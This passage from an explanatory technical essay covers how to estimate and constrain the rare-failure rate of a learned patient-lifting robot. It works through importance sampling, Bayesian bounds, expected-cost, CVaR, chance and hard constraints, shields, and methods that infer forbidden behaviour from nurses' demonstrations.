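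Waymo pools the miles from all its software releases because dividing them by release would leave too few for a useful comparison. The total therefore covers several years of service, not just the version now on the road. Waymo relies on other tests and a safety case to approve a new release. Applying the old record to the new software requires assuming that the update hasn't made a rare failure more common.

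Aviation's target of one failure per billion hours is much stricter. At 25 miles an hour, 271.3 million miles is about 11 million hours. If the failure in question had never occurred in that time, those hours would have supported a limit of one per 3.6 million hours, almost 300 times looser than aviation's target.

### Making failures more common in simulation

A simulator can run thousands of lifts at once without hurting anybody. It can also concentrate on dangerous ones, provided the developer corrects for having done so. This correction is the idea behind *importance sampling*. If f(x) is the real probability of a set of conditions x and q(x) is the probability used in the simulation, each simulated failure counts as f(x)/q(x) of a failure:

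$$\hat p = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \mathbf{1}[\text{failure in run } i]\;\frac{f(x_i)}{q(x_i)}$$

Suppose the sheet slips in one lift in 10,000, and the robot drops the patient in one of every hundred slips. The drop rate is one in a million. The developer simulates 10,000 lifts and makes the sheet slip in half of them. About 50 end in a drop, and each counts as 0.0001/0.5, or 1/5,000, of a drop. The estimated drop rate is (50/10,000) × (1/5,000), which is one in a million. Ordinary sampling would need about 50 million lifts to produce 50 drops.

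The estimate depends on knowing how often sheets slip, and it can miss other causes of drops. If patients who grab the bed rail cause a drop once in 100,000 lifts, the 10,000 simulated lifts will probably contain no such drop, and the true rate will be eleven times the estimate.

To find dangerous conditions automatically, Uesato and colleagues trained a failure predictor on earlier, less robust versions of an agent. They then tested the final version more often in situations the predictor rated as risky. This made estimating the failure rate orders of magnitude faster, as long as the final version failed in situations similar to those where earlier versions had failed.

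*Splitting* is another form of rare-event simulation. The developer divides the route to a failure into stages, such as increasing angles of tilt, and restarts many copies of the simulation from the runs that reach each stage. If one run in ten gets from each stage to the next, six stages give a probability of one in a million, and 1,000 runs per stage may be enough to estimate it. The stages have to lie on the real route to failure. Stages based on tilt would miss a failure in which the hand suddenly lets go of an upright patient.

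*Adaptive stress testing* uses a second learning program to search for failures. This program controls disturbances such as a slipping sheet, a sudden grab or a faulty sensor reading. It earns reward for causing a drop and loses reward for using improbable disturbances, so after enough training it tends to find the most likely ways for the policy to fail. The method gives engineers concrete examples to fix, but it doesn't estimate the failure rate. If the search finds nothing, the policy may be safe or the search may have been poor.

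All these methods also depend on the simulator reproducing the relevant physics and human behaviour. If the simulator has no bed rail, for example, more sampling will not produce a patient who grabs one.

### Starting with evidence from elsewhere

The zero-failure rule ignores everything the hospital knew before the test. A Bayesian calculation can include it, but the answer then depends on the prior, and few people could defend a complete probability curve over possible drop rates. *Conservative Bayesian inference* asks for much less. The assessor might state only a probability θ that the drop rate is at or below some very small value ε. The calculation then uses the least favourable prior that fits this statement. It puts θ exactly at ε and everything else just above the limit p, where a dangerous robot is most likely to pass. After n failure-free lifts, the confidence that the rate is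 no higher than p is at least

$$\frac{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n}{\theta(1-\varepsilon)^n + (1-\theta)(1-p)^n}$$

With a limit of one in a million and an ε of one in a billion, an assessor who starts 90% confident needs about 750,000 clean lifts to reach 95%, a quarter of what the zero-failure rule requires. An assessor who starts 50% confident needs 2.9 million, so that prior barely reduces the number of lifts needed. A single drop would invalidate the argument, because a robot with a rate of one in a billion would almost never drop anyone in 750,000 lifts.

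Where could the initial 90% come from? One candidate is the developer's track record. Littlewood and Strigini calculate that if a development method has succeeded in all n of its previous uses, and the assessor had no earlier opinion about it, the probability that it succeeds next time is

$$\frac{n+1}{n+2}$$

Reaching 90% requires eight earlier robots, each built in a comparable way and already known to meet the requirement. Someone would have had to show that each of the eight met it, using the same kind of evidence the hospital is now trying to avoid collecting.

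### Proof from a model

A mathematical proof can cover infinitely many situations without testing any of them. An engineer might prove, for example, that the robot never drops a patient as long as the friction between its hands and the patient's clothing stays above a certain value. Littlewood and Strigini point out that the proof may contain a mistake, though they expected better techniques to reduce this risk greatly. The harder problem they raise is that a proof applies to a formal description of the robot and its surroundings, which may differ from the real ones.

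They suggest treating the second problem as a probability too. In the worst case, the robot fails every time an assumption is false, so

$$p_{\text{cat}} \le P(\text{failure} \mid \text{assumptions hold}) + P(\text{assumptions fail})$$

A correct proof makes the first term zero. If the friction is too low in one lift in 100,000, the upper bound on the drop rate is also one in 100,000. The hospital still needs about 300,000 measurements to establish how often the friction is too low, but it can take them with a sensor and some hospital gowns.

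Proving anything about a large learned policy is difficult, so engineers can add a small separate monitor that stops unsafe lifts. *Littlewood and Rushby's Approach Through Specialist Architecture* describes how to calculate the risk for such a system. Suppose one in 1,000 of the policy's lifts becomes unsafe, and the assessor gives the monitor a 1% probability of containing any fault. The chance of a drop is then at most 0.001 × 0.01, or one in 100,000. The multiplication avoids the problem with the three program versions, which could fail together on a difficult lift, because the difficulty of a lift doesn't affect whether the monitor contains a fault. The assessor still has to justify the 1%, and the monitor has to be able to prevent the drop once it detects the danger.

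### Why one demonstration was enough for the return bound

Brown and Niekum's bound fell to 0.94 after a single demonstration because the algorithm had to infer only the reward weights from it. The algorithm already had the probabilities of every move and slip in the grid world, so it could compute average returns without running any episodes.

The hospital has no such complete model of its beds and patients, and the missing parts are likely to include the rare events that cause drops. An omitted hazard wouldn't loosen the return bound, because it would appear in neither the demonstration nor the model.

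Averages are also easier to estimate from real episodes. If returns lie between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality guarantees that 185 independent episodes are enough to estimate the average to within 0.1 with 95% confidence. An unseen event with a probability of one in a million can shift that average by at most a millionth, which is negligible for this estimate. But a requirement of no more than one drop in a million lifts depends on differences that small.

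Suppose the hospital builds its model from 1,000 recorded lifts, and no patient has a seizure in any of them. A model that copies the observed frequencies gives seizures a probability of zero, so every return or drop rate is computed from it as if seizures never happen. By the zero-failure rule, however, those lifts are compatible with a seizure rate as high as one in 334.

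## Which kinds of constraint limit the chance of failure in one episode?

Even with a good simulator and a list of states that must not occur, the hospital has to write the requirement in a form that a learning algorithm can train against. Reinforcement learning uses four main forms of constraint. An *expected-cost limit* caps the average amount of unsafe behaviour across all episodes, and a *CVaR limit* caps the average across the worst ones. A *chance constraint* caps the share of episodes in which anything unsafe happens, and a *hard constraint* forbids unsafe behaviour altogether. Kushwaha, Ravish and colleagues (2026), in *A Survey of Safe Reinforcement Learning and Constrained MDPs*, call hard constraints the strictest form and expected-cost limits the most common.

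### Expected-cost limits

The designer gives each step a cost, which is zero when nothing is wrong and positive otherwise. The cost of an episode is the total over its steps, and the limit applies to the average over episodes:

$$C = \sum_{t} c(s_t, a_t), \qquad \mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

Here d is the budget. Because the cost is separate from the reward, a comfortable or quick lift can't compensate for a fall the way it could in the expected return. But safe lifts can still compensate for unsafe ones.

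If each unsafe step counts as 1 toward a limit of 25, a robot could take 25 unsafe steps in every lift and still comply. For this reason, Chen, Subramanian and Paternain (2023), in *Probabilistic Constraint for Safety-Critical Reinforcement Learning*, consider such limits unsuitable for many safety-critical uses.

An expected-cost limit does imply something about single episodes. Costs are never negative, so if a share p of episodes cost at least x, the average is at least px. Therefore

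$$P(C \ge x) \le \frac{d}{x}$$

With a budget of 25 for expected cost, at most a quarter of episodes can have a total cost of 100 or more. This bound usefully limits the chance of failure only when the budget is much smaller than the cost of one failure. If every failure has a cost of at least 1 and the budget is 0.01, at most 1% of episodes can contain a failure.

Many algorithms enforce the budget by subtracting a penalty from the return, equal to λ times the amount by which the average cost exceeds d. They raise λ while the average is above d and lower it when the average is below d. Tetteh and Fleming (2026) point out in *Safe on Average, Unsafe in the Tail* that this adjustment depends only on the average. Two policies with the same average cost therefore get the same penalty, even if one spreads its cost evenly across episodes and the other concentrates it in a few terrible ones.

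### When an expected cost equals a probability

A designer can choose the cost so that its average is the catastrophe probability, as in Uesato and colleagues' failure score. Wagener and colleagues assign a cost of 1 when the agent first enters the unsafe set, after which it can never leave the set or incur more cost. Ending the episode at the first failure has the same effect. Each episode's total cost is then either 0 or 1, so without discounting, a limit of 0.01 on the expected cost is exactly a 1% limit on the chance of failure. Any algorithm for constraining expected costs can train an agent under this limit.

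With discounting, the expected cost no longer equals the probability of failure in an episode. Wagener and colleagues show that the discounted cost is a weighted average of the failure probabilities for episodes of different lengths, with the most weight on short ones. With a discount factor of 0.99 and thirty steps a second, the average length under this weighting is about 100 steps, or just over three seconds. A policy that dropped every patient ten seconds into the lift would have an expected discounted cost of $0.99^{300}$, or about 0.049, and so would meet a 5% limit.

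### CVaR limits

Javed and colleagues apply CVaR to reward functions. Applied to the costs of episodes, the same measure captures unlucky lifts:

$$\text{CVaR}_{\alpha}(C) = \frac{1}{\alpha}\int_{1-\alpha}^{1} F_C^{-1}(u)\, du \;\le\; d$$

$F_C^{-1}(u)$ is the cost that a share $u$ of episodes do not exceed. For α = 0.1 and 100 test episodes, the formula gives the average cost of the ten highest-cost episodes.

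The table compares three hypothetical robots. Each lift lasts 1,000 steps, and each unsafe step has a cost of 1. The middle row has the same costs as an example from Tetteh and Fleming.

| Unsafe steps | Mean cost | Average of the worst 10% | Lifts with a failure |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 in every lift | 25 | 25 | 100% |
| 100 in one lift in ten | 10 | 100 | 10% |
| 1,000 in one lift in 1,000 | 1 | 10 | 0.1% |

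All three robots meet an expected-cost limit of 25. Only the robot that fails in one lift in ten exceeds a CVaR limit of 25. The robot that fails in every lift meets that limit too, because each of its failures is short.

A CVaR limit on the worst tenth of episodes caps how often episodes go over budget. If a tenth or more went over, the average of the worst tenth would also be over, so meeting the limit means that fewer than one episode in ten exceeds the budget. The limit can't guarantee a much lower rate. If 9% of episodes cost 27 and the rest cost nothing, the worst tenth averages 24.3, which is within the limit.

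The cap is tighter for episodes with very high costs. For any x above the budget, at most a fraction αd/x of all episodes can have a cost of x or more. For a cost of 1,000, this is one episode in 400, compared with one in 40 under an expected-cost limit of the same size. A designer could make α smaller to cover rarer events, but measuring the worst 0.1% of episodes requires running thousands of them.

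### How bad the worst episodes are in practice

Tetteh and Fleming measured these tails in Safety-Gymnasium, a standard set of simulated robot tasks. They tested five well-known algorithms that train against an expected-cost limit, using a budget of 25 and episodes of up to 1,000 steps. In the navigation tasks, a robot has to reach a goal or press a button without touching hazards. After training, each policy ran for 100 episodes, each with a new layout. These are the results for PointGoal1, the one task on which they ran all five algorithms:

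| Algorithm | Return | Mean cost | Average of the worst 10% |
|---|---|---|---|
| TRPO-Lagrangian | 25.7 | 47 | 110 |
| SAC-Lagrangian | 25.4 | 48 | 116 |
| FOCOPS | 25.4 | 52 | 134 |
| CPO | 2.9 | 19 | 139 |
| PPO-Lagrangian | 10.2 | 55 | 229 |

On two harder navigation tasks, the worst tenth averaged between 246 and 455. Across all three tasks, these averages ranged from 4.4 to 18.2 times the budget, though the highest figure comes from a single training run.

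Most of these policies also missed the limit they were trained to meet. Of the nine combinations of algorithm and task, only CPO on PointGoal1 had a mean cost below 25, so it is the only example of a policy that meets the limit on average but far exceeds it in its worst episodes. Later tests in the same paper add two more examples, on a box-pushing task. One algorithm had a mean cost of 20 and a tail of 204, and another had a mean of 8 and a tail of 76. Both had returns of about zero.

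Tetteh and Fleming tried four stricter approaches, including one that continually tells the robot how much of its budget remains and one that penalises the predicted tail directly. They trained 38 policies on two navigation tasks. None of the policies with comparable measurements after training brought the worst tenth of episodes within budget. As the penalties grew, the robots almost stopped doing the task and their return fell towards zero, but they still had very bad episodes, with the tail staying above about 130.

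Results were different in the locomotion tasks, where a simulated body has to run without exceeding a speed limit. OQ-SAC, a method that Tetteh and Fleming adapted from earlier work, kept the tail within budget in every training run on three of the four tasks. On the fourth, it succeeded in four of five runs, and the other run had a tail of 28.3. In single-run tests, some ordinary expected-cost algorithms also succeeded when trained with a budget of 5 or 10 instead of 25.

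Tetteh and Fleming suggest that the tail is controllable when a robot can regularly produce episodes that are both safe and productive. One OQ-SAC policy for running stayed within budget in all 200 test episodes and kept a high return. On the button-pressing task, only 7% of test episodes were safe and had a high return. They present this link only as an association. At least one method controlled the tail in every locomotion task and none did in any navigation task, so some other difference between the two kinds of task could explain the results. Most results also rest on three training runs, with ten episodes in each tail, simple sensor readings and a single type of cost.

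One of their smaller comparisons shows that a policy can go over budget less often but by more. They trained one policy with a single hazard on the map and another with two. The two-hazard policy stayed within budget in 94% of episodes, against 90% for the other. But the worst tenth of its episodes had an average cost of 116.2, against 40.9, so the 6% that went over budget must have averaged at least 177. A CVaR limit would favour the single-hazard policy. A limit on how often episodes go over budget would favour the two-hazard policy, and that frequency is what matters for a catastrophe.

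### Chance constraints

A chance constraint limits that frequency directly:

$$P(s_t \in S_{\text{safe}} \text{ for all } t = 0, \dots, T) \ge 1 - \delta$$

A chance constraint is the same as requiring the catastrophe probability to be at most δ, if the safe set contains everything outside the failure set. Nobody has to decide how bad a fall is, and short failures count as much as long ones. The sample requirement for the lifting robot, one drop in 20 million lifts, is a chance constraint with δ = 0.00000005. Policy B drops one patient in a thousand, so it violates this constraint however well its other lifts go.

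Chance constraints are harder to train against because most algorithms learn from signals that add up step by step, while the safety of a whole episode is a product of per-step values, equal to 1 if every step is safe and 0 otherwise. Chen and colleagues derived a way to adjust a policy using this product. In its simplest form, the safety part of the adjustment is zero unless the entire episode was safe, so the algorithm learns nothing about safety from a failed lift. Their improved version estimates at each step how likely the robot is to stay safe until the end, so it can also learn from the safe part of an episode that later fails.

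### An expected cost that guarantees safe episodes

The alternative is to set an expected-cost limit so strict that it implies the chance constraint. Let U be the number of unsafe steps in an episode with T + 1 steps. Any failed episode has at least one, so

$$P(\text{failure}) = P(U \ge 1) \le \mathbb{E}[U]$$

If the average fraction of unsafe steps is at most δ/(T + 1), an entire episode is safe with probability at least 1 − δ. Chen and colleagues take this condition from earlier work and analyse how much it reduces performance.

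For T = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the permitted fraction of unsafe steps is 0.01/1,001, or about one step in 100,000. This is an average of one unsafe step per hundred episodes. A limit of 1% of steps would allow an average of ten unsafe steps per episode, so every episode could contain a failure, and the limit would not ensure that 99% of episodes are safe.

The converse does not hold. Suppose a robot drops one patient in 200, and each dropped patient lies on the floor for 500 steps. Then 99.5% of its lifts are safe, which is better than the hospital asked for. But it averages 2.5 unsafe steps per lift, 250 times what the stricter condition permits. To satisfy that condition, it could drop at most one patient in 50,000.

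The extra strictness can reduce the return, because it excludes policies that the hospital would have accepted. Chen and colleagues bound the loss. If P* is the best expected return under the chance constraint and $\hat{P}^*$ the best under the stricter condition, then

$$\hat{P}^* \le P^* \le \hat{P}^* + \hat{\lambda}^*\,\delta\,\frac{T}{T+1}$$

The multiplier $\hat{\lambda}^*$ is the rate at which the return under the stricter condition would rise if the permitted unsafe fraction increased. If it is 200, then with δ = 0.01 the hospital loses at most 2 units of return. The two problems are the same when δ is zero, but the multiplier can rise as δ shrinks, since the last few failures may be the hardest to remove. The result also assumes that the robot's policies are flexible enough to represent any behaviour.

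Chen and colleagues compared the two approaches on a simulated lunar lander, with a target of keeping its speed below a limit throughout 95% of flights. Without any constraint, 84.3% of flights met the limit, and with an expected-cost constraint, 89.0% did. Training directly on the chance constraint raised this to 93.3% with the simple method and 95.3% with the improved one. The improved method's return was close to that of the unconstrained lander. In a simulated driving task, the improved method had a safety score of 99.1% and a return of 14.6, while the expected-cost method had a safety score of 89.4% and a return of 7.9.

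Each lander policy flew 200 test flights. By the zero-failure rule, even 200 flawless flights would support an upper limit of only about 1.5% on the chance of failure per flight. Chen and colleagues prove that the policies produced during training meet the constraint on average over a long run, so any one of them, including the last, could violate it.

### Chance constraints on real robots

*Towards Probabilistically Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Mestres, Gabbita and colleagues, 2026) extends chance constraints from simulation to a Unitree G1 humanoid and a small Crazyflie drone. Training on the all-or-nothing safety signal tended to stall, so the paper uses a version of the stricter expected-cost condition.

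In this scheme, an unsafe step adds almost 1 to a total, and a safe step subtracts at most δ/(T + 1), or less if it is near the edge of the safe set. The average total must be zero or below. For the humanoid, δ was 0.1 and a ten-second episode had 500 steps, so offsetting one unsafe step takes about 5,000 safe ones, or ten complete episodes.

In each round of training, PPO, a widely used learning algorithm, computes a change to the policy. If the change satisfies a condition designed to keep the estimated cost within its limit, the method accepts it. Otherwise, the method looks for the closest change that satisfies the condition.

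The humanoid learned to walk, squat and crawl under limits on its posture. While squatting, for example, it had to keep its base at least 0.4 metres off the ground. In simulation, it violated these limits in far fewer episodes than a humanoid trained with plain PPO. On the squatting task, it was also safer than humanoids trained with two standard expected-cost algorithms. PPO with a penalty for unsafe behaviour did about as well when the penalty had the right weight, but Mestres and colleagues found no clear way to choose that weight in advance.

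The learned policies ran on the physical robots without further training. The humanoid carried out its whole-body movements, and the drone flew between changing targets, avoided approaching obstacles and stayed inside its arena. These runs are good evidence that the policies transfer from simulator to hardware. Mestres and colleagues report them as demonstrations, without a failure rate, so they don't establish that 90% of the humanoid's episodes or 95% of the drone's would be safe. Even those targets allow a failure rate at least a million times that of one drop in 20 million lifts.

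Mestres and colleagues acknowledge that their experiments don't fully match their theorems. The experiments did not meet the theorems' conditions on the number of episodes per update or the size of each update. Standard shortcuts in the algorithm introduced errors of unknown size. In the crawling task, the height limit also became stricter during training, which the analysis doesn't directly cover.

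Discounting widens the gap. Mestres and colleagues prove that with a discount factor γ below 1, the failure probability is at most δκ instead of δ, where

$$\kappa = \frac{1-\gamma^{T+1}}{(T+1)(1-\gamma)\gamma^{T}}$$

With the γ = 0.99 used in training, κ is about 30 over 500 steps, so the humanoid's 10% limit becomes 300%, which rules out nothing. Dividing the permitted unsafe fraction by κ would restore the 10% guarantee, but it would make an already strict condition about thirty times stricter.

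### Confidence in the training is not safety of an episode

Safety guarantees in papers on safe learning often hold "with high probability", but this may not be a probability over episodes. *Sampling-Based Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Vignola, Lee and colleagues, 2026) studies a robot that must stay within its safety limit while learning how the world responds to its actions. The method draws many possible versions of the world from a statistical model and accepts only policies that meet a slightly stricter cost limit in all of them. With enough versions, at least one is likely to be close to reality.

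Their theorem states that, with probability at least 1 − 2δ, every policy the robot uses during learning satisfies

$$\mathbb{E}[C] \le d$$

The probability is over the randomness in learning, such as which versions of the world the method drew and what data the robot collected. What holds with that probability is an ordinary limit on expected cost. With δ = 0.025 and a budget of 25, the hospital could be 95% confident that every policy had a mean cost of at most 25 and still see a failure in every lift.

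It would help to assign a cost of 1 to the robot's first failure in each lift and no cost to anything else. If the expected cost per lift were then limited to 0.01, the hospital could be 95% confident that no policy failed in more than 1% of lifts. But if the robot learned over 500 lifts, each with the full 1% risk, the chance of at least one drop during learning would be 99.3%.

Vignola and colleagues also tested a version of the method on a remote-controlled race car that had to drive around a stack of tyres. The cost was the kinetic energy the car lost in collisions. Over three training runs, the car improved on its starting policy and stayed within its cost limit, while a version that relied on the average prediction had higher costs. The car could still have an occasional light collision without exceeding the limit. The researchers leave constraints on every state, rather than on an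 average total, to future work.

### Hard constraints

A hard constraint removes the averaging and the tolerance:

$$c(s_t, a_t) \le d \quad \text{at every step } t, \text{ with probability } 1$$

If the cost marks unsafe states, this is a chance constraint with δ = 0. Kushwaha and colleagues give the example of a limit on the torque in a robot's joints. Exceeding it once can cause permanent damage. They note that learning algorithms often leave such limits to a separate mechanism, such as a *shield* that replaces an unsafe action before the robot carries it out.

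Wagener and colleagues built a shield that hands control to a backup policy whenever the learner proposes an action that looks much more dangerous than the backup's own choice. The learner receives a penalty each time, so it learns to stay safe without the shield. They guarantee that the finished policy's discounted chance of failure is at most the backup's plus an allowance for imperfect learning, so the bound is again on a probability.

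The quality of the shield used in training affects how safe the policy is once the shield is removed. In one experiment, a simulated running robot had to keep part of its body within a range of heights. A simple shield that predicted the height after the next action prevented every violation during training, but the resulting policy was consistently unsafe on its own. Shields that looked several steps ahead produced policies that were safe without them. A hospital that had tested a robot only with its shield on would therefore have little evidence that the robot was safe without it.

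Sometimes no useful policy can satisfy a hard constraint. If a patient may have a seizure at any moment, and some seizures make a drop unavoidable, the robot can reduce the probability of a drop to zero only by refusing to lift. Designers therefore assume limits on what can happen, such as a maximum force with which a patient will push. As with the proof about friction, the hospital then has to measure how often the assumption fails.

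All four forms also need someone to mark the unsafe states before training starts, including those that nurses avoid without thinking to list them.

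## How are constraints inferred from demonstrations?

Nurses reveal some of what they avoid by passing up easier ways to do the job. Two of Miller and colleagues' policies launched a simulated person into the air because their reward depended only on distance. Throwing a patient would score well under that reward, yet nurses never do it. An observer who knew the reward and had watched a few lifts could reasonably conclude that throwing is forbidden, even if no nurse had said so.

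*Constraint inference* turns this reasoning into an algorithm. It uses a set of demonstrations and, usually, the reward the demonstrator was pursuing to estimate which states, actions or features the demonstrator treated as forbidden.

### Better routes that nobody takes

*Learning Constraints from Demonstrations* (Chou, Berenson and Ozay, 2018) developed the idea for robots whose tasks involve minimizing a known quantity, such as path length. Suppose an expert completes a task safely with the lowest possible value of that quantity. Any *trajectory* (the full sequence of states and actions from start to goal) that has a lower value and that the robot could physically carry out must break an unknown rule, because otherwise the expert would have taken it.

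The algorithm uses a model of how the robot moves to sample trajectories that do better than the demonstrations on the task's objective. It then divides the space into cells and looks for a set of forbidden cells such that no demonstration enters any of them and every sampled trajectory enters at least one.

Trajectories with higher returns than the demonstrated ones greatly narrow down the possible constraints. A five-by-five grid has about 34 million possible sets of forbidden cells. After four demonstrations, 256 of those sets leave every demonstrated path open, but only three of them also block every higher-return path. More demonstrations wouldn't show which of the three is right, because no task in that grid has a higher-return path through just one of the two cells in doubt.

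If a trajectory scores better than the demonstration on the task objective, it must contain a forbidden state, but we don't yet know which state it is. To narrow it down, the algorithm can change a short stretch of the demonstration and keep the rest. If the new trajectory differs in only one state and scores better, that new state must be forbidden.

The same logic limits what a robot can learn from demonstrations. If a robot moves at most 10 centimetres per step, its first step from a safe state into a forbidden region can take it only 10 centimetres deep. Chou and colleagues prove that the robot can therefore be certain a state is forbidden only if it lies in the region's outermost 10 centimetres. The demonstrations can't rule out that states deeper inside are safe. This hardly matters once the robot has learned the whole outer layer, since it would have to enter that layer to get any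 deeper.

Ordinary inverse reinforcement learning could explain the same detours with a penalty, but a penalty can fail when the task changes. Liu, Xu and colleagues (2024) illustrate this in *A Comprehensive Survey on Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* with a shortcut that earns 10 and a detour that earns 9. The expert always takes the detour. A ban on the shortcut explains this, and so does a penalty of 1.5, which reduces the shortcut's value to 8.5. If the detour earns only 8 in a new building, a robot that learned the penalty takes the shortcut, while a robot that learned the ban still takes the detour. The ban is right if the shortcut is deadly, but too cautious if the expert merely disliked it.

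### Scobee and Sastry's method

Several sets of forbidden states often fit the same demonstrations, so an algorithm needs a way to choose between them. Scobee and Sastry (2019), in *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, choose the constraints that make the demonstrations most probable.

Constraint inference starts from a *nominal reward* and a nominal model of the world, both of which leave out the unknown constraints. For example, a general model of cars might allow speeds of up to 500 km/h. If drivers on a particular road never exceed 100 km/h, a speed limit would explain why they behave differently from the model's predictions.

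Their model of the demonstrator resembles the Boltzmann-rational one, but it assigns probabilities to whole trajectories:

$$P(\xi \mid C)=\frac{e^{R(\xi)}}{Z(C)}, \qquad Z(C)=\sum_{\xi \text{ allowed by } C} e^{R(\xi)}$$

Here ξ (xi) is a trajectory, R(ξ) is its total nominal reward and C is the set of constraints. A trajectory that breaks a constraint has probability zero. Z(C) is the normalising sum, which makes the remaining probabilities add up to 1. The probability of N independent demonstrations is

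$$P(D \mid C)=\frac{1}{Z(C)^N}\prod_{i=1}^{N} e^{R(\xi_i)}$$

If a new constraint rules out any demonstration, the probability of the demonstrations falls to zero. Otherwise, it removes only other trajectories from the sum Z(C). Because the demonstrations and their rewards are fixed, a smaller Z(C) makes the demonstrations more probable. The best constraint therefore removes the most probability while still allowing every demonstration.

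Suppose a nurse can take a patient across a ward by a direct route with a reward of −2, a window route with a reward of −3 or a long route with a reward of −4. In every demonstration, the nurse takes the long route.

| Forbidden routes | Normalising sum | Probability of the long route |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.135 + 0.050 + 0.018 = 0.203 | 0.09 |
| Direct | 0.050 + 0.018 = 0.068 | 0.27 |
| Direct and window | 0.018 | 1 |

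Banning only the window route would raise the probability to just 0.12, so the direct route is the better one to ban first. The direct route may have a wet floor and the window route a cable across it, but the algorithm works without this information.

One demonstration would be weak evidence for either ban, because under the model an unconstrained nurse would take the long route 9% of the time. But the chance of an unconstrained nurse taking it ten times in a row is about one in 29 billion.

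### Why an unrestricted search forbids everything unseen

We can add a fourth route, out through the corridor and back, with a reward of −10. It is slow, so the nurse has an obvious reason to avoid it. But with the direct and window routes banned, the model still gives the corridor route a probability of 0.0025, so banning it too raises the probability of the long route from 0.9975 to 1.

Forbidding anything else the nurse didn't do also makes the demonstrations more probable, because it removes trajectories that each add a positive amount to the normalising sum. A search that only maximised this probability would therefore forbid every state and action that doesn't appear in a demonstration.

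Scobee and Sastry prevent this with a greedy algorithm that adds one simple constraint at a time, forbidding a single state, action or feature:

1. For each candidate constraint, the algorithm calculates the share of trajectories that would break it at any point. A trajectory that spends ten steps in a forbidden state counts once, as it does in the definition of catastrophe probability.
2. It adds the constraint that removes the largest share without ruling out a demonstration.
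3. It recalculates the probabilities and repeats, until the next constraint would improve the fit too little.

Greedy choices aren't always the best combination, but Scobee and Sastry prove that two greedy choices remove at least 75% as much probability as the best possible pair, and that the figure never drops below 63% for longer lists.

The stopping rule uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far the model's predictions are from the observed mix of trajectories. When every demonstration takes the long route, the divergence is minus the natural logarithm of that route's probability. It starts at 2.41, falls to 1.31 after the ban on the direct route, and reaches almost zero after the ban on the window route. Banning the corridor would reduce it by only 0.0025. With the threshold of 0.1 that Scobee and Sastry used for their main results, the algorithm would leave the corridor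 open.

This threshold measures how much a constraint helps explain behaviour, not how dangerous breaking it would be. If the corridor passed an open stairwell, the algorithm would still allow the corridor, because the extra distance already explains why nurses stay away. Banning a harmless route with a reward of −6 would reduce the divergence by 0.13, so the algorithm would ban it. Chou and colleagues' method wouldn't ban it, because it infers danger only from trajectories that are better than the demonstrated one.

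The threshold also does not depend on the number of demonstrations. One trip by the long route leads to the same bans as a hundred identical trips, although one trip is much weaker evidence.

### A grid and an obstacle

Scobee and Sastry tested the algorithm on a nine-by-nine grid where agents travelled from the bottom-left corner to the bottom-right. Agents could move in eight directions, and the nominal reward favoured short paths. From 100 demonstrations, the algorithm correctly identified forbidden features, actions and states.

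The inference method missed a ban on moving diagonally up and to the left. An agent heading for the bottom-right corner would almost never make that move even without the ban, so its absence from the demonstrations was expected. In a task with a goal at the top left, a robot using the inferred constraints could make the forbidden move repeatedly.

The researchers also varied the threshold and the number of demonstrations. With fewer than ten demonstrations and a very low threshold, the inferred constraints matched the observed behaviour closely, but many of them were false. More demonstrations reduced the share of false constraints.

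In another test, 16 volunteers walked around an obstacle on the floor. Scobee and Sastry divided the floor into one-foot squares and learned the nominal reward from people walking through the same space without the obstacle. The algorithm found the obstacle in the middle of the room. It didn't mark every square the obstacle covered, but those it marked made the others unlikely to be visited. It also marked three squares that were free. A hospital could use the same approach when something on a ward has changed, provided it had recorded how people moved before the change.

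The method works only if every demonstration obeys the constraint. If one nurse hurried across the wet floor once, the algorithm could no longer ban the direct route. It also assumes that actions have predictable results, but taking a lift doesn't. *Maximum Likelihood Constraint Inference from Stochastic Demonstrations* (2021) extends the method to uncertain outcomes by banning actions whose chance of leading to a forbidden state exceeds a threshold. In the paper's grid-world test, the threshold was 25%, so an action with a 20% chance of entering a forbidden state would have been allowed. The first five constraints the algorithm added were correct. The sixth, at the edge of the area the demonstrations covered, was false, and the algorithm missed real constraints further out.

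### Neural constraints

Checking states one by one is impractical for a robot with many joints. *Inverse Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Anwar, Malik and colleagues, 2020) replaces the list of forbidden states with a neural network that scores each state-action pair between 0 and 1, where a score near 1 means the pair is allowed. A trajectory's score is the product of the scores for its steps.

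Training alternates between a policy and the network. The policy learns in a simulator to maximize nominal reward under the current constraint. The network then raises its scores for what the expert did and lowers them for what the policy did. If the policy takes a shortcut that the expert never takes, the shortcut's score falls and the next policy has to find another way. Where the expert and the policy behave alike, the changes cancel out.

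A separate term in the training objective discourages unnecessary bans by pushing all scores towards 1. The researchers also reuse trajectories from older policies, weighted by importance sampling, because training a new policy after every update would take too long.

One of their tests resembles the case of the throwing robot. An agent on a rectangular track earned 3 points each time it moved onto a gold tile, but its designers wanted it to travel round the track. Without a constraint, it scored more than the expert by stepping on and off a single gold tile. It matched the expert's performance once the learned constraint was added.

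The method also worked on HalfCheetah and Ant, two simulated robots that can run backwards more easily than forwards. The hidden rule was not to go more than three units behind the starting point. In these tests, an adapted imitation-learning method did equally well.

The two methods differed when the researchers transferred the Ant's constraints to a simple point-shaped robot and to an Ant with two disabled legs. With Anwar and colleagues' constraint, both robots performed as well as an expert. With the imitation method's constraint, they broke no rules but earned less than robots trained without any constraint, apparently because the constraint forbade too much. The transfer test therefore gives better evidence that a method has found the actual rule, because a robot can match an expert in the original task even if its inferred constraint bans a lot of harmless behaviour.

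Anwar and colleagues aim to learn hard constraints, but they train the policy under a small expected-cost limit. The network never outputs a score of exactly 1, so every policy has some expected cost, and a limit of zero would rule them all out.

### A posterior over constraints

The methods above return a single estimate of the constraints. In *Bayesian Methods for Constraint Inference in Reinforcement Learning*, Papadimitriou, Anwar and Brown (2022) instead calculate a posterior, which gives a probability to each possible set of constraints. According to Liu and colleagues, the method uses a random walk like the one in Brown and Niekum's bound to sample sets of forbidden states together with a penalty for entering them.

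A simplified version of the ward example shows the advantage of a posterior. Before seeing any demonstrations, the robot gives each route a 50% chance of being banned. After one trip by the long route, the probability of a ban is 86% for the direct route and 76% for the window route. After ten trips, both bans are almost certain. But the probability of a ban on the corridor is still only 51%, because avoiding such a slow route is little evidence of a ban. Scobee and Sastry's greedy algorithm would treat the corridor as allowed, whereas a robot with a posterior could recognise its uncertainty and ask a nurse.

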